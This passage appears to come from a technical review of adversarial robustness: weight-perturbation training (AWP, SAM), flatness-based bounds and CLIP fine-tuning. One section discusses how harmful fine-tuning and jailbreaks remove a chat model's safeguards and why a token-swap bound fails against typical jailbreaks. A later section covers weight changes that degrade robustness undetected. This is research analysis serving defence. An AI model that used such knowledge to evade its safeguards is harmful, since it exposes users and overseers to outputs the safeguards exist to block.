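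That reasoning applies to one input at a time. The same weight change does not affect the output for the input (4, −3), because 0.012 × 4 − 0.016 × 3 = 0. A corruption that makes only one answer in a thousand wrong hardly raises the average loss, so a network can have a low worst-case loss change even though many of its answers are individually easy to change.

Rescaling weakens the connection further. If W is multiplied by ten and the next layer's weights are divided by ten, a ReLU network's input robustness stays the same. But the weight change needed to imitate a given δ becomes ten times as large, so the layer appears ten times as hard to corrupt.

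The opposite conversion, from a weight change to an input change, is not always possible. W must map some input to the vector Ax, and a layer with more outputs than inputs cannot produce every vector.

### Word vectors and jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues apply this conversion to the embedding layer of a language model. Here x is a list with a 1 for the chosen token and zeros elsewhere, so Wx is that token's word vector. They argue that the embedding matrices of current models have full rank, so for any word vector there is some x that produces it. Any harmful change to a word vector is then equivalent to some change in the input. They use this to link two ways of removing a chat model's safeguards, a few steps of harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get answers that the model should refuse).

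The equivalent input change may be impossible to type, though, because it can be a blend of many tokens in fractional or negative amounts, and a prompt can contain only whole tokens.

Their bound runs in the safer direction, from weights to inputs. Replacing one token with another throughout a text has the same effect as keeping the text and overwriting the first token's word vector with the second's. If k swaps involve word vectors that lie distances d₁ to d_k apart, the equivalent weight corruption has length

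d = √(d₁² + … + d_k²)

Chen and colleagues use this length in their guarantee for models run with random noise on the weights. The guarantee then gives an approximate limit on how far the swaps can lower the average score. The protected region is as small as before, with d at most about 0.0038 in the earlier example. Four equally distant swaps use up twice as much of it as one swap.

Besides the added noise, the bound assumes that the noisy model handles the original prompt well and that the attacker only swaps tokens. It doesn't cover attacks that add many tokens or use random capitals to change how words are split into tokens. Swapping tokens with nearly identical word vectors, such as "hi" with and without a leading space, has a negligible effect, but Chen and colleagues say that only a small fraction of swaps are like this. They call the analysis heuristic, and the bound offers little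 protection against a typical jailbreak, which rewrites or extends the prompt.

### Corrupting inputs and weights together

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), the method of Wu, Xia and Wang, adds a weight corruption a to adversarial training:

min over w of max over a of the average over examples of [max over δ of L(w + a; x + δ)]

One update works as follows:

1. Build an adversarial version of each input in the batch, usually with ten PGD steps.
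2. Compute the gradient of the loss on these inputs with respect to the weights. Move each layer's weights along it by a fixed fraction γ of that layer's L2 norm, which gives the corruption a.
3. Compute the gradient again at w + a, using the same adversarial inputs.
4. Remove a and update w with the second gradient.

The last three steps amount to a SAM update on adversarial inputs, with a separate relative budget for each layer. Wu, Xia and Wang chose a relative budget partly because of the rescaling problem. The extra gradient adds only about 8% to training time, because the search for adversarial inputs already takes ten gradients per batch.

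ResNet-18 classifiers were trained with and without weight corruption and attacked with 20 PGD steps. The table shows their robust accuracy on test images at the best point in training and at the end.

| Dataset and input budget | Best, without AWP | Best, with AWP | End, without AWP | End, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ 8/255 | 53.36 | 59.12 | 44.49 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 27.22 | 30.71 | 20.82 | 30.28 |
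| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 69.15 | 72.69 | 65.93 | 72.08 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 128/255 | 41.33 | 45.60 | 35.27 | 44.66 |

In every row the gain is larger at the end of training than at the best checkpoint, so weight corruption prevents much of the robust overfitting. The "best" scores are slightly too high for both methods because the researchers picked that checkpoint by its score on the test attack.

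The gains were smaller against AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. On CIFAR-10, with wide ResNets and an L∞ budget of 8/255, AWP raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 52.60% to 54.04%. For TRADES, a variant that balances robustness against accuracy on clean (unaltered) images, robust accuracy rose from 53.08% to 56.17%. For RST, which also trains on extra unlabelled images, it rose only from 59.53% to 60.05%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. These results ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard in 2020.

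The direction of the corruption mattered a great deal. Random weight changes had to be about as large as the weights themselves to flatten the loss as much as AWP did with γ = 0.005, and at that size they made the network hard to train and lowered its robustness. AWP also lowered both training and test robustness when it was too strong (γ = 0.02), even though that setting gave the flattest loss and the smallest gap between the two.

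### AWP in 2026

Researchers still use AWP as a baseline and as a component of newer methods. *GRAPE* (2026) borrows AWP's idea of stabilising training around the current weights, but adds hidden units to the network during training. In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) add a penalty on correlations between weights. They derive it from a PAC-Bayes bound for adversarial inputs that treats the weights as random and correlated, whereas earlier bounds assumed they were independent. Minimising the correlations exactly would take too long, so the penalty uses an estimate based on the signals entering the last layer.

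Their experiments compare the penalty directly with AWP. The table shows robust accuracy against AutoAttack when each is added to TRADES.

| Network and data | TRADES | With AWP | With S2O | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 48.6 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 26.9 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 29.9 |

AWP helped more than the newer penalty in all three rows, and combining them worked best in two. Extra data can help more than either method. Jin and colleagues list robust accuracies of 60.7% to 61.4% on CIFAR-10 for wide ResNets trained with a million generated images.

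As with AWP, the smallest gap between training and test robustness did not coincide with the highest test robustness. When Jin and colleagues raised the strength of their penalty from 0.1 to 0.3 in plain adversarial training, the gap shrank from 6.4 to 5.1 points, but test robustness fell from 55.1% to 54.2%.

*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) extends weight corruption to CLIP. Its method, GRACE, trains small low-rank additions to the weights and corrupts the network within a similar low-rank space, corrupting layers with high curvature more. GRACE also keeps the network's internal representation of an image similar when either the image or the weights change. The table compares four ways of fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet. The attack has an L∞ limit of 4/255 and uses one of AutoAttack's four components. Curvature is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, in the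 same unit throughout.

| Fine-tuning | Curvature | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 74.86 | 0.00 |
| WiSE-FT, which stays near the original weights | 3.3 | 70.20 | 0.00 |
| TeCoA, an adversarial method | 1.8 | 52.54 | 24.40 |
| GRACE | 1.6 | 74.21 | 25.44 |

Chopra and colleagues take this as evidence that sharp minima make a model vulnerable to adversarial inputs. But the two flatter models were also the only two trained on adversarial inputs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of flatness from that of adversarial training. Their tests of GRACE's individual parts have the same problem, because the part that corrupts the weights also uses adversarial inputs. It is clearer that GRACE is about as robust as TeCoA, with clean accuracy almost 22 points higher.

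### SAM without adversarial inputs

A cleaner test corrupts only the weights during training and then attacks the inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023) did this with SAM. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to more datasets and attacks. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 32/255.

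| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, weight budget 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

Compared with SGD, SAM improved robust accuracy by 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The paper's opening example shows a larger gain on CIFAR-100, from 3.4% to 25.4%, because its baseline is Adam, which produced a less robust network than SGD.

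Adversarial training gave much higher robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. Using a smaller L2 training budget of 16/255 reduced that loss considerably. The CIFAR-100 classifier then had 74.3% clean accuracy and 57.9% under attack, more than twice SAM's accuracy under attack. SAM's remaining advantages are that it doesn't lower clean accuracy and needs two gradients per update rather than about eleven.

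AutoAttack is a strong attack, but the budget here is small, at a quarter of the usual L2 budget of 128/255. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, changes each value by about half of one 8-bit step.

SAM's robustness falls quickly as the attack budget grows. In CIFAR-100 tests by Wei and colleagues, raising the L∞ budget from 1/255 to 2/255 cut SAM's robust accuracy from 28.3% to 6.5%. At the same two budgets, ordinary training scored 13.6% and 1.7%, while adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 scored 60.3% and 50.6%. At the standard attack budget of 8/255, a network trained only with SAM would probably misclassify almost every attacked image.

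The benefit also varies by network and by type of input change. Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, SAM raised a wide ResNet's score from 39.6% to 42.0% and a vision Transformer's from 21.3% to 24.2%. SAM also made a language model that classified film reviews more resistant to two word-replacement attacks, reducing the success rate of one from 22.7% to 17.1% and the other from 84.1% to 74.5%. On images altered by fog, snow and similar effects, standard SAM scored 32.6%, slightly worse than ordinary training at 34.9%.

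Zhang, He and colleagues explain the gain with a toy model that has two kinds of input feature. One feature gives the right answer with probability p, and no small change can reverse it. The other n features point only weakly towards the right answer, by η on average, so a small change can turn them against it. A linear classifier is more robust when it gives the reliable feature more weight relative to the combined weight of the others. In ordinary training, this ratio is

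ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)

Adversarial training with an L∞ input budget r multiplies the ratio by η/(η − r) if r is smaller than η. SAM with a small weight budget ε multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.1, an input budget of 0.05 doubles the ratio, while a weight budget of 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%, although the two budgets measure different things. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis does not apply directly to networks with many layers. Still, in both the toy model and the experiments, SAM pushes the network in the same direction as adversarial training, but much less strongly.

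### Weight changes that harm only robustness

*Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2023) shows that small weight changes can make a network much more vulnerable to adversarial inputs while barely reducing its accuracy on ordinary inputs, so measuring accuracy alone can miss the loss of robustness. This also happens in networks trained for robustness.

Sun and colleagues compute the worst-case loss change on ordinary inputs, so their measure could miss this harm entirely. It would need to use the loss on adversarial inputs recomputed for each corrupted network, which is how Wu, Xia and Wang measured sharpness. A routine accuracy check after deployment could miss the harm for the same reason.

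Flatness also gives only limited protection against adversarial inputs. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) analyse a measure of flatness for the final layer and conclude that it implies robustness only close to the original input. Further away, they find that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. Overconfidence flattens the loss in these regions, as it does in language models.

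Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found an error in the local certificate that Walter and colleagues derived from flatness. The certificate assumes that if the average slope of the loss is zero, the slope is zero for every training example. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The slopes of the three examples then cancel on average, but none is zero. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.0023, over 210 times the limit set by the certificate's formula.

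The omitted slope also matters in trained networks. Opazo took five ResNets and 2,048 test images and changed the features entering the final layer by 0.1% of their length, in the steepest direction. In every case, the loss rose by more than the curvature term alone allows. The corrected bound restores the slope:

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖₂‖g‖₂ + D²‖d‖₂²/8

Here d is the change to the features, g is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to them, and D is the largest distance between the final-layer weights of any two classes. If ‖g‖₂ = 0.5, D = 2 and ‖d‖₂ = 0.1, the loss can rise by at most 0.055. A guarantee for pixels also requires knowing how much the earlier layers can amplify a change in the image, which the flatness of the final layer does not measure.
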